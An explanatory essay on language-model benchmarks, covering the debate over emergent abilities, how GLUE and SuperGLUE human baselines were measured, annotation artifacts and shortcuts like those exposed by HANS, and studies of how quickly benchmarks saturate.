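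Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied that Treebank perplexity had nothing to do with GPT-3's impact. A trend line shows when models reach a given score, but not which abilities come with it. As far as he knew, nobody in 2018 had predicted that a model with 1.5 billion weights would write like GPT-2, or that one about a hundred times larger would learn tasks from a few examples. He suspected that the overall curve is smooth because it averages thousands of separate abilities, each of which improves abruptly. He had already remarked in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the published benchmark scores gave little hint of what GPT-3 could write.

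Task scores did not always move in step with word prediction. Between GPT-2 and GPT-3, Treebank perplexity fell by 43%, but GPT-3 was still at chance on WiC, the word-sense task in SuperGLUE. In arithmetic, scores rose sharply with a small improvement in prediction. The second-largest version of GPT-3, with 13 billion weights, solved two-digit additions and subtractions only about half the time and three-digit ones less than 10% of the time. The full model got 80% of three-digit additions right, though its loss was only about 12% lower by OpenAI's fitted curve.

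Barnett answered that the lack of correct forecasts counts against a theory only if its supporters were making forecasts. Another commenter replied that such forecasts would have been extremely valuable, so their absence suggests nobody knew how to make them.

Christiano said that people who extrapolate usually extrapolate the scores they care about, and he offered to bet on benchmarks or revenue, so his defence didn't depend on perplexity. He thought GPT-3 had surprised people because trends continued when pessimists had expected them to break. Gwern was one of those pessimists, and wrote that he had thought the returns to size might be fading by 100 billion weights. Gwern also extrapolated a task score, estimating from the graphs that a model with about 10 trillion weights would solve WinoGrande, a large set of pronoun problems.

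T5's five sizes, which grow in roughly equal steps, allow a small test of Christiano's claim. Suppose a forecaster had only the three smallest models, calculated the average gain per step in log-odds, and continued it for two more steps:

| Suite | Forecast for 11 billion weights | Actual score | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 92.2 | 90.3 | 87.1 |
| SuperGLUE | 92.6 | 88.9 | 89.8 |

The forecasts are 2 and 4 points too high. They roughly predict how strong the largest model would be, but the SuperGLUE forecast puts it above the human baseline, when it actually scored just below. A small error in a forecast score can shift the predicted date of a milestone by a lot, and Yudkowsky cared about milestones. He granted that the right milestone is much harder to name in advance than to recognise afterwards, which makes his position difficult to test. He also said that both sides would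 probably forecast the near future by extending straight lines.

*What will be the best perplexity score by a language model* (Barnett, 2021) asked forecasters to predict the record Penn Treebank perplexity at the end of 2024. The median prediction from 18 forecasters was 19.9, hardly better than GPT-3's 20.5. Continuing the 2014–2019 trend from GPT-3 would have given about 9. Metaculus annulled the question, so there is no result to compare with either the forecast or the trend.

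### Do abilities emerge suddenly?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) turned Gwern's observation into a definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. They collected dozens of examples from prompted models, including three-digit addition and WiC. On WiC, prompted models up to and including GPT-3 stayed at chance, and PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, was the first to do clearly better.

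Wei and colleagues also found that the loss was already improving on several tasks where accuracy stayed flat among small models. These models were giving more probability to the right answer, but not enough to produce it.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) explains how this can happen. Suppose an answer has five digits and the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is p⁵:

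| Accuracy per digit | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |

The first column rises steadily, while the second stays near zero and then shoots up. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits instead, most of the sudden rise disappeared. Using more test questions, they also found that small models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, over 92% of the apparently emergent abilities occurred under two metrics, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the right option has the highest probability.

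This is a strong argument against the idea that something abrupt happens inside the network. It is weaker against Gwern, because a person who needs a sum needs every digit right, and a smoother metric chosen afterwards doesn't help anyone who had to forecast the results. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on some tasks, performance stays at chance until the pretraining loss falls below a threshold, even when the metric is smooth. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well, which supports Barnett's use of loss as a general measure. But researchers still have to run the task to find its threshold. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models: A Survey* (2025) still describes these abilities as poorly understood.

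WiC also shows that the threshold depends on the method. Fine-tuned T5, with a sixteenth as many weights as GPT-3, already scored far above chance on WiC in 2019, so GPT-3's failure may reflect prompting as much as the network.

*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) used results from eleven families of models to predict the scores of models trained with ten times as much computation. For the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult subset of BIG-Bench, the average error was 6 percentage points. For individual tasks it was 18 points, which was still much better than chance.

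GLUE fits that pattern, since even the sudden rise on WNLI moved the nine-task average by less than 3 points. But an error of 6 points is large when predicting when models will pass a human baseline. BERT was 6.6 points below GLUE's baseline in October 2018, and XLNet passed it about eight months later. Owen's forecasts also take the amount of computation as given, whereas a forecaster in 2018 would have had to predict how quickly developers would increase it.

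## What did passing the human baseline show?

XLNet passed GLUE's human baseline in July 2019, and DeBERTa passed SuperGLUE's in January 2021. These dates depend as much on the human scores as on the systems, and most of the human scores came from crowdworkers who had practised on 20 or 30 examples. Some systems had also learned to choose the right label from patterns in the data, without using the skill the task was designed to test.

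### How researchers measured human performance

Nangia and Bowman hired crowdworkers through the Hybrid platform to label GLUE examples. For each task, a worker read short instructions and labelled 20 practice examples. Workers needed at least 65% right to continue, but this filter was weak because they could look up the correct labels and change their answers. The main phase paid about $17 an hour and covered 500 random test examples per task, or 145 for WNLI. Five people labelled each example, and the majority answer counted. GLUE's organisers scored these answers against the hidden labels, for an average of 87.1.

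Nangia and Bowman called their human baseline a conservative estimate and expected that people could do better, particularly with more training. Scores on CoLA, which tests judgments of whether English sentences are acceptable, support this view. The crowdworkers scored 66.4, while linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3 in an earlier study. But using the students' score would raise the human GLUE average by only half a point, and XLNet's 88.4 would still be higher.

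The instructions were a bigger problem. For the Quora questions, the workers had to infer from 20 examples what counts as a paraphrase, while BERT had 364,000. Nangia and Bowman therefore also scored only the examples on which all five workers agreed. This removes both examples that the instructions don't settle and examples that are hard. To tell the two apart, they obtained BERT's scores on the same examples, since a system with a large training set should do badly only on the hard ones. The table gives the average where a task has two metrics.

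| Task | People, all examples | People, unanimous examples | BERT, all examples | BERT, unanimous examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (acceptable English) | 66.4 | 83.6 | 60.5 | 69.2 |
| MRPC (news paraphrases) | 83.6 | 91.9 | 87.4 | 90.8 |
| QQP (Quora questions) | 70.0 | 81.8 | 80.7 | 85.3 |
| MNLI (entailment) | 92.4 | 98.9 | 86.3 | 93.6 |
| RTE (entailment) | 93.6 | 97.4 | 70.1 | 73.0 |
| WNLI (pronouns) | 95.9 | 97.5 | 65.1 | 59.3 |
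| GLUE score, all nine tasks | 87.1 | 93.7 | 80.5 | 83.5 |

The human lead over BERT grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. On MRPC, people went from behind BERT to slightly ahead of it.

If 93.7 is the real human level, no system in GLUE's list of records had reached it by January 2022, when the top score was 91.3. That comparison is unfair to the systems, though, because BERT also scored higher on the unanimous examples than on the full test, by 3.0 points. If later systems gained as much, a score of 90.7 on the full test would be equivalent to 93.7 on the unanimous examples. DeBERTa passed 90.7 in January 2021, a year and a half after XLNet passed 87.1.

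BERT's gain may be a poor guide because it gave the same answer to every WNLI example, and that answer happened to be right less often on the unanimous ones. On the other eight tasks it gained about 4.05 points on average. A system that gained as much on those tasks and nothing on WNLI would gain 4.05 × 8/9 = 3.6 points overall. The equivalent score would then be 90.1, which T5 passed in October 2019. A stricter baseline therefore puts GLUE's crossing date between three and eighteen months later, if better systems gain about as much on unanimous examples as BERT did.

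### Unequal conditions for people and machines

The human baseline for SuperGLUE combines results from several studies. For WiC, MultiRC, ReCoRD and RTE, the Wang group used human scores from earlier papers. For the other four tasks, it hired crowdworkers, who labelled up to 30 practice examples and had to do at least as well as the median worker to continue. Five workers then labelled each of 100 test examples per task, or all 146 for WSC.

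Declerck and colleagues went through these procedures and found that people and machines had often taken different tests. On BoolQ, the yes/no questions, systems answered all 3,245 test questions and people answered 100. People got 89% right, and a score of 89% on 100 questions has a standard error of

√(0.89 × 0.11 / 100) = 3.1 points.

BoolQ is one of SuperGLUE's eight tasks, so its sampling error alone shifts the human average by about 0.4 points, nearly as much as DeBERTa's 0.5-point lead. The error could have made the human average too high or too low, so it makes the date when models passed the baseline uncertain but doesn't show that the baseline was too low.

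Other differences more clearly put people at a disadvantage. Most tasks used a majority vote, which is usually more accurate than the average voter, but the WiC baseline of 80% is an average of individual scores. The SQuAD 1.1 baseline compares one person's answer with other people's answers, which probably understates what people can do. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour for ReCoRD to $23.75 for the tasks the SuperGLUE team ran itself, and the pay for MultiRC is unknown. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay reduced some human scores.

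People scored about 9 points below T5 on MultiRC. If they had matched T5 on that task, the human baseline would have been 90.9 instead of 89.8, and DeBERTa's 90.3 would not have passed it.

Some MultiRC labels are wrong. For a question about what changes the motion of a moving object, "Mass of the object" is labelled correct and "The object's mass" incorrect. For the age at which an art collector died, "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" are labelled correct, but "81" is labelled incorrect. In BoolQ, one passage calls shower gel a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet "yes" is the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with it. A system fine-tuned on thousands of examples can learn the patterns in a dataset's labels, but a person has little chance of learning them from 30 practice examples.

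WiC has a related problem, because word senses have no sharp boundaries. Declerck and colleagues asked 25 people at a language technology conference in Copenhagen whether "line" means the same in "I tried to make a call, but the line was dead" and "A dedicated line". Eleven said yes, the official answer, and fourteen said no.

Declerck and colleagues chose their examples by hand and did not estimate how many labels are wrong, so the effect on the scores is unknown. They also take the lower scores on some tasks when Nangia and Bowman kept only the unanimous examples as a sign that the systems had learned quirks of the data. This argument is weaker than it looks, because BERT scored lower only on WNLI, where it always gave the same answer, and on one of the two metrics for sentence similarity. Declerck and colleagues conclude that there is no real evidence of superhuman performance, but that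 nobody has shown that people are still better either.

Even with a fairer human baseline, the benchmarks would test only part of what people do with language. In *On General Language Understanding*, Schlangen (2023) classifies language use by how easily the participants can respond to each other and how much background they share. In his view, the large general benchmarks all test one extreme, text for a reader who can't respond and shares little context with the writer. Face-to-face conversation, where children first learn language, is at the other extreme. CommitmentBank includes transcribed conversations, but systems only label them and don't take part in any.

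### Clues in the second sentence

The systems' scores can also overstate their skill. For SNLI and MNLI, a crowdworker saw one sentence and wrote three more, one that had to be true, one that might be true and one that could not be. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier, fastText, to identify which of the three types a written sentence, the hypothesis, was without the first sentence. The classifier uses only single words and pairs of neighbouring words.

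| Test set | Always the most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MNLI, other kinds of text | 35.2% | 52.3% |

To find the clues, they measured how strongly each word goes with each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label))]

The value is zero if the word is as common with that label as it is overall, and log 2 if it is twice as common. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction. So was "cat", probably because many of SNLI's first sentences describe photographs of dogs. Entailed sentences tended to use general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", and neutral ones added details such as "tall" or a purpose.

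SNLI's instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. For the sentence "Two dogs are running through a field", they gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of an entailment and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as an example of a neutral sentence. Length was another clue to the label, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral.

Gururangan and colleagues then called a test example "easy" if fastText got it right and "hard" if it didn't, and tested three strong systems on both groups. All three predate BERT. These are their accuracies on MNLI, for the same kinds of text as in training:

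| System | All | Hard | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 72.0% | 55.8% | 85.3% |
| ESIM | 74.1% | 59.3% | 86.2% |
| DIIN | 77.0% | 64.1% | 87.6% |

Gururangan and colleagues conclude that researchers had overestimated these systems, which is fair because artifacts raised every system's score. But artifacts explain much less of the improvement from one system to the next, which comes mostly from the hard examples. DIIN beat DAM by 8.3 points on the hard examples and by 2.3 on the easy ones. Hard examples are 46% of the test set, so they account for 0.46 × 8.3 = 3.8 of DIIN's 5.0-point lead.

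Deleting the easy examples would not solve the problem. If researchers removed every contradiction that contains "no", the word would become a sign of the other two labels. Replacing the crowdworkers with language models doesn't solve it either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers can also predict many labels from the hypothesis alone when a language model wrote it. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, so the models' sentences may share patterns.

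### Shortcuts based on word overlap

Other shortcuts use both sentences but ignore most of their structure. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) looked for three of them. The last two columns show how many MNLI training examples each shortcut gets right and wrong. Each row includes the cases in the rows below it.

| Shortcut | False conclusion it leads to | Right in MNLI | Wrong in MNLI |
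|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence entails any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| A sentence entails any unbroken string of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| A sentence entails any complete phrase or clause in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

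McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS, in which each shortcut is right half the time. They wrote ten sentence templates per shortcut, five for each answer, and generated 1,000 examples from each template, or 30,000 in total. They then trained four systems, including BERT Base, on MNLI and tested them on HANS.

All four models almost always answered "entailment". They were therefore nearly perfect where the shortcut gives the right answer but mostly scored below 10% where it doesn't, although guessing would give 50%. BERT did better than the others on two of the three shortcuts but was still far below chance. It never recognised that "The judge called the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer called the judge", but it scored 49% when the false conclusion came from a clause after "if".

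People found the test harder than MNLI. Crowdworkers got 76% right, and three linguists got 97%. But the crowdworkers did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), so they don't seem to have relied on the same shortcuts.

McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data, because other research had found that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects. To test this, they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI's 393,000 and retrained the systems. BERT then did very well on HANS, while its MNLI accuracy rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. Two versions of BERT can therefore have almost the same benchmark score but handle word order very differently.

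Some of what BERT learned from the added examples was another shortcut. In one experiment, McCoy and colleagues withheld the passive sentences that entail the second sentence but kept those that don't. BERT then got every passive that entails the second sentence wrong, probably because it had learned that a passive means "not entailed".

HANS exposes a serious gap in what the systems had learned, but it can explain very little of their scores. The first row of the table covers the MNLI training examples in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. There are 2,419 of these out of 392,702, or 0.6%. If the test set has a similar mix, the shortcuts add about half a point at most to a system's score. A looser reliance on shared words could matter more, but HANS doesn't measure that.

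### Questions written to defeat the systems

Reading comprehension systems had a similar weakness. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) added a distracting sentence to the passages in SQuAD, and the average F1 of sixteen published systems fell from 75% to 36%. The best score on the ordinary test was then 84.7%, not far below the human score of 91.2%. High SQuAD scores were therefore an unreliable sign of comprehension even before pretraining began to raise them. The experiment can't show whether pretraining made systems more robust, because all sixteen predate ELMo and BERT.

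*Adversarial NLI* (2019) collected three rounds of entailment examples that people wrote to exploit the weaknesses of existing models. RoBERTa had passed GLUE's human baseline in July 2019. After training on the new data, it scored 71.3% on the first round, 43.3% on the second and 43.0% on the third. A version that received only the hypothesis scored 42.6% on the second round and 41.5% on the third, so access to the premise was almost no help in those rounds.

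Scores on such tests understate general ability because the examples are hard by design. Declerck and colleagues warn that the people writing the examples may concentrate on a few properties of one model and give too much weight to rare cases. A model with different weaknesses would find some of the examples easier.

### The GLUE diagnostic set

GLUE's diagnostic set is also hard by design. The GLUE team took sentences from sources such as news and Wikipedia and edited each one in two ways to make a pair. Each pair gives two examples, one in each direction. For instance, "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the reverse doesn't hold. Because the sentences in a pair share most of their words, word overlap is little help in predicting the label. The team also checked for annotation artifacts with Gururangan and colleagues' method, and hypothesis-only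 classifiers got 32.7% and 36.4% right, close to chance.

The best system of July 2019 scored 0.42 on this set, where 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.80. The human score is the average for six NLP researchers on a sample of 100 examples, whereas GLUE's main human baseline comes from crowdworkers, so the gap partly reflects a higher standard. But crowdworkers did almost as well on SuperGLUE's simpler two-way version of the set, scoring 0.77.

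The launch systems were good at sentences with "all" and similar words, where the word often points to the answer. They did badly when a negation reverses the direction of an inference. For example, if the timing of a meeting has not been considered, it has not been set, but if it has not been set, it may well have been considered. By July 2019 systems had improved on double negation but still did worse than chance on some other types of example.

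Later systems had much less of this weakness. Apart from Vega v2, the leading SuperGLUE entries that Declerck and colleagues list scored between 0.68 and 0.73 on the two-way version, not far below human performance.

### How much of the rise was real?

Scores can also rise because researchers use the same test set for years and keep whatever does well on it. GLUE's hidden labels and submission limits reduce this risk, but Declerck and colleagues note that it can persist if successful methods spread faster than others. In 2020, Miller and colleagues tested for this problem on SQuAD by collecting new test sets. On new questions about Wikipedia, they found no evidence that systems had overfitted the original test set. On other kinds of text, the systems' scores fell by an average of 3.8 points for newspaper articles, 14.0 for Reddit posts and 17.4 for Amazon reviews, while people's scores hardly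 changed. Systems that did better on the original test also tended to do better on the new ones. The gains on SQuAD were therefore real, but the scores overstate how well the systems would do on other kinds of text.

*Adversarial NLI* contains similar evidence for entailment. RoBERTa trained only on its 163,000 examples scored about 86% on MNLI, as high as BERT trained on 943,000 examples from SNLI and MNLI. A version given only the hypothesis scored between 52% and 55%. Much of what RoBERTa learned from one dataset therefore applied to another, and most of its success on MNLI required both the premise and the hypothesis.

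Gururangan and colleagues' split gives a rough lower limit for MNLI. ESIM, which did about as well as the best system at GLUE's launch, averaged 73.6% over the two MNLI test sets, and T5 reached 92.1% in October 2019, a gain of 18.5 points. The easy examples make up 53% of the test data, and ESIM already got 85.7% of them right. If T5 got every one right, they would account for

0.53 × (100 − 85.7) = 7.6 points.

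The other 10.9 points, or 59% of the gain, must come from examples that fastText could not solve from the hypothesis alone. If T5 got 95% of the easy examples right, which is more plausible, the share rises to 73%. Both figures may be somewhat high, because a stronger classifier would find clues in some of the hard examples.

GLUE entrants use the same classifier for MNLI and the diagnostic set. By mid-2019 the best systems had closed about three-quarters of the gap between the launch systems and people on MNLI, but only about a quarter of the gap on the diagnostic set. They had become much better at ordinary entailment examples, but not yet much better at the logic that some examples require.

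A reasonable guess is that about two-thirds of the overall rise in GLUE scores reflects better handling of language, and the rest comes from dataset clues, labelling habits and task-specific tricks. This guess relies heavily on MNLI, one of nine tasks, and the share probably varies between tasks. On the Quora questions, for instance, BERT's lead over people fell from 10.7 points to 3.5 when Nangia and Bowman kept only the examples on which all annotators agreed, so much of that lead came from matching Quora's labelling conventions for paraphrases.

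## Did later benchmarks saturate at the same speed?

The top GLUE score passed the human baseline 15 months after launch, and the top SuperGLUE score took 20 months. If that speed was unique to the switch to pretraining, later benchmarks should have lasted longer. Some did, but many that developers use today barely separated the best systems within two years of release. How long a benchmark lasts depends heavily on its design, so lifetimes are weak evidence of whether progress sped up or slowed down.

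### From the first score to the human score

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, plotted popular benchmarks on a common scale, with each benchmark's first score at −1 and its human baseline at 0. They wrote that models had once taken decades to reach human scores and now routinely took only a few years. In 2023 Kiela and three co-authors updated the chart for Contextual AI, a company that builds language-model products, and spelled out the calculation:

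scaled score = (score − human baseline) / |first score − human baseline|

A model's scaled score equals the share of the gap closed minus 1. For example, BERT closed 61% of GLUE's launch gap, so its scaled score is −0.39.

The curves for GLUE and SuperGLUE rise slightly more steeply than those for later language benchmarks. Kiela and his co-authors link this to a change in testing after GPT-3, when researchers increasingly prompted models instead of fine-tuning them. Prompting gave lower scores at the time, so the gentler curves don't show that progress slowed.

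The 2023 update also claims that GLUE saturated within a year and SuperGLUE even faster. SuperGLUE's top score did close most of its gap to the human baseline in the first five months, but it took longer than GLUE's top score to pass the human baseline.

By 2023, Kiela and his co-authors regarded even HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test designed to be hard for machines, as basically solved. Among the newer benchmarks on their chart, BIG-Bench Hard was the only one where models still scored well below people. The chart covers only benchmarks that were popular and had a human baseline, so it can't show how typical these curves are.

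### Thousands of benchmarks at once

Ott and colleagues collected results for a much larger sample of 3,765 benchmarks, 1,318 in language and the rest in computer vision. Only 661 of the language benchmarks, about half, had results from three or more dates. Most of the others had results from too few dates to show any trend.

The study classified curves by shape only for benchmarks with at least five record scores spread over at least a year. Steady growth was the most common shape, at 43% of the curves, but the counts combine language and vision, so they don't show how common each shape was in language alone. The five-record rule probably also excludes some of the fastest cases, because a benchmark on which two or three systems were enough to reach the maximum score would not qualify.

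The data came from Papers With Code, a website that collected published results. To check its coverage, Ott and colleagues drew 365 papers at random from those that cited a sample of 20 datasets, and found that 14 reported a new record. This suggests that about 291 of all the citing papers did so. Papers With Code had 95, or about a third. Because the estimate is based on only 14 papers, the true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to two-thirds. Missing records can make steady growth look like a long flat stretch followed by a burst.

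Researchers created new language benchmarks much faster between 2015 and 2018. From 2019, they stopped setting new records on many benchmarks. They introduced fewer new ones in 2020, mostly for inference and reasoning, which Ott and colleagues attribute to models becoming more capable. This is consistent with pretrained models having saturated a generation of benchmarks, but records also stop when researchers lose interest in a benchmark. Ott and colleagues concluded that progress on benchmarks is "rather unpredictable and prone to unexpected bursts".

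### Lifetimes compared

The table compares seven benchmarks but does not use the same endpoint for all of them. For the first three, the endpoint is the human baseline. For MATH-500 (competition mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), it is the highest score that Akhtar and colleagues list, dated by the release of the model that achieved it.

| Benchmark | Launch | Best score at launch | Finishing line | Months | What changed or complicates the comparison |
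|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | June 2016 | 51.0 | human F1 of 91.2, September 2018 | 27 | the first human figure was 86.8, which a system passed after 17 months |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 70.0 | human baseline of 87.1, July 2019 | 15 | the baseline came 13 months after launch; new format for WNLI |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | human baseline of 89.8, January 2021 | 20 | the winning entry combined several models |
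| MATH-500 | March 2021 | 6.9 | top score of 99.2, April 2025 | 49 | the launch score comes from a larger version of the test |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 38.8 | top score of 87.7, July 2025 | 20 | the top score is not a human baseline |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2022 | – | not saturated in the 2026 study | – | subset of BIG-Bench chosen for its difficulty |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2025 | – | not saturated in the 2026 study | – | the study's scores may already be out of date |

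SQuAD took only slightly longer to saturate than GLUE and SuperGLUE, and nearly all of its gains came before BERT, so benchmarks were already saturating quickly before pretraining. Rapid gains continued afterward, with GPQA Diamond scores rising from 38.8 to 87.7 in the time SuperGLUE took to reach its human baseline.

The later benchmarks rose faster in points per month. GLUE gained about 1.1 points a month up to its human baseline, MATH-500 about 1.9 up to its top score and GPQA Diamond about 2.4. But GLUE started at 70.0, which left it much less room to rise, and points on different tests aren't directly comparable. MATH-500 lasted four years mainly because GPT-2 could hardly solve any of its problems when the benchmark launched.

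### What makes a benchmark saturate?

Akhtar and colleagues also looked for the causes of saturation in their 60 language benchmarks. To select these, they began with 190 benchmarks from 61 reports that leading developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They mainly kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had up-to-date scores, and added others to cover more types. The sample was therefore less likely to include benchmarks that developers had already abandoned.

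Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% had an index of at least 0.7, which the study counts as high saturation. Among those more than five years old, 54.5% did. Most benchmarks that saturate therefore seem to do so early, although the study compared different benchmarks at one moment rather than following the same ones over time.

The study lists six hypotheses about what speeds saturation up or slows it down, although its text counts five.

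| Hypothesis | What Akhtar and colleagues found | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Public test sets saturate faster than private ones | similar index values for 56 public and 4 private benchmarks | none |
| English-only benchmarks saturate faster than multilingual ones | higher saturation among English-only benchmarks, but they were 16 months older on average | none after allowing for age |
| Human-written benchmarks resist saturation better than synthetic or mixed ones | expert-written ones did better than others of similar age; synthetic ones also had low saturation but were recent | partial |
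| Closed answers, such as multiple choice, saturate faster than open ones | no meaningful difference between 28 closed and 31 open benchmarks | none |
| Older and more popular benchmarks saturate faster | average index of 0.60 above five years and 0.51 below two; no significant effect of citations after allowing for age | weak for age, none for popularity |
| Free-form questions resist saturation better than questions built from templates | no significant difference between 46 free-form and 14 templated benchmarks | none |

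The result on private test sets is the least informative, because four benchmarks are too few to show much. GLUE is at least consistent with it, since GLUE saturated even though its labels were hidden.

Akhtar and colleagues then put all these properties into one statistical model. A benchmark's age and test set size had the most consistent effects. Both results are tentative, because the link with age on its own was not statistically significant, and a model with many predictors can fit 60 benchmarks closely even if the predictors are not real causes.

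The effect of test-set size is partly built into the index, because the expected error shrinks as the test set grows. If the best system scores 90% and the fifth 88%, the index falls from 0.94 with 1,000 questions to 0.82 with 10,000 and 0.52 with 100,000. A larger test measures small differences better, but this doesn't mean systems take longer to master it.

A high index also doesn't mean that systems have solved a task. LiveBench, whose makers update its questions regularly, had an index of 0.99 with top scores of only about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues take as a sign of stagnation. MATH-500 had a lower index, 0.92, although its top scores were between 98.2% and 99.2%.

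*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applied the same index to four types of task and found a similar division. The mathematics benchmarks with high saturation all had nearly perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, and all but one had high saturation. Among question-answering benchmarks, scores on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, were high but still distinguished between models, while those on Natural Questions and QuAC clustered well below the maximum.

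Majumdar explains the pattern with a limit that no model can pass:

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output Y, and I(X; Y) is the part of it that the input X removes. An arithmetic problem determines its answer, so R* is 1. If half of the uncertainty about a good story comes from the reader's taste, which the prompt doesn't contain, R* is 0.5. More context can raise R* for a factual question but not for a matter of taste.

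This is a plausible reason for scores to level off below 100, but the benchmark data aren't a direct test of it, because benchmark scores don't measure R*. The writing scores could also be low because the graders are poor, and Natural Questions and QuAC may look saturated partly because few developers still report scores on them. Majumdar's results use the same formula as the index, so they can't independently confirm it. They do give a second reason not to treat the 29 highly saturated benchmarks as 29 solved tasks.

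### Why lifetimes are a poor gauge of progress

The people who create a benchmark choose how hard it is. SuperGLUE dropped tasks on which BERT scored too close to humans, and BIG-Bench Hard kept only tasks that were difficult for the models of the time. MATH-500 would have saturated much sooner if its problems had been as easy as primary-school arithmetic. A benchmark can therefore last longer because its questions are harder, even if models are improving just as fast.

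Researchers also spread their effort very unevenly across benchmarks. Among the language datasets whose first results date from 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as the other 78% together. A benchmark that few teams attempt can stay well below its ceiling for years. In Ott and colleagues' sample, 35% of the most popular language and vision datasets had a public leaderboard, compared with none of the least popular. Akhtar and colleagues found no separate effect of popularity, but nearly all their benchmarks were widely used, so they had little chance of detecting an effect of neglect.

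Test questions can also leak into the training text, which lets a model reproduce memorised answers instead of working them out. Balloccu and colleagues, cited by Akhtar and colleagues, estimated in 2024 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark examples. Leakage was a smaller problem for GLUE than for public tests that anyone can copy onto a web page, because GLUE's organisers kept some of the labels secret. Akhtar and colleagues list contamination as a known problem with MATH-500, so memorisation may explain part of the rise in its scores to 99.2. They list no known problem with GPQA Diamond.

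Kiela and colleagues wanted to replace fixed tests with Dynabench, an online platform where people write examples that a current model gets wrong and other people check the answers. Researchers train a better model on the new examples and start another round. Progress then means that the model is harder to fool. In the later rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, which used this approach, fewer than one in ten attempts by crowdworkers succeeded. But Kiela and colleagues expected expert linguists to succeed more often, so the rate could change because different people took part, even if the model had not improved.

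### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI, which compiled the figures on model size, tries to measure progress across benchmarks that have saturated. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks, including SuperGLUE, HellaSwag and BIG-Bench Hard. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which resembles the one exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. If some models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, their results show how much harder the second test is. Other models can then go on the same scale even if they took only one.

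Epoch AI estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope a for each benchmark. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a · (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, after scores are adjusted so that random guessing gets zero. The slope, a, determines how long the benchmark stays useful. If a is 0.3, a model needs about 15 more points of capability to go from 10% to 90%. If a is 0.1, it needs about 44. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that speed, they would take about a year to go from 10% to 90% on the steeper benchmark and about three years on the shallower one.

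The index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links the change roughly with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and with more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results. Non-reasoning models gained only 6 points a year.

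METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. This trend also accelerated, by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence in three of four measures (the ECI, METR's and an index of mathematics benchmarks) that progress was faster than a single straight line from 2023 would predict.

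The earlier rate is less certain than the later one. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored 136.6 eighteen months later. Depending on GPT-4's true position in that interval, the best score rose by between 4.4 and 10.6 points a year over that period. Even the highest figure is below 14, so progress accelerated even allowing for this uncertainty, but possibly by much less than 90%.

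The jump measure used for BERT gives a modest result here. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 3.8 points ahead of GPT-4 after 15 months, a rate of 3.0 points a year. Then o1-mini gained another 6.6 points in less than three months:

6.6 / 3.0 − 0.2 = 2.0 years.

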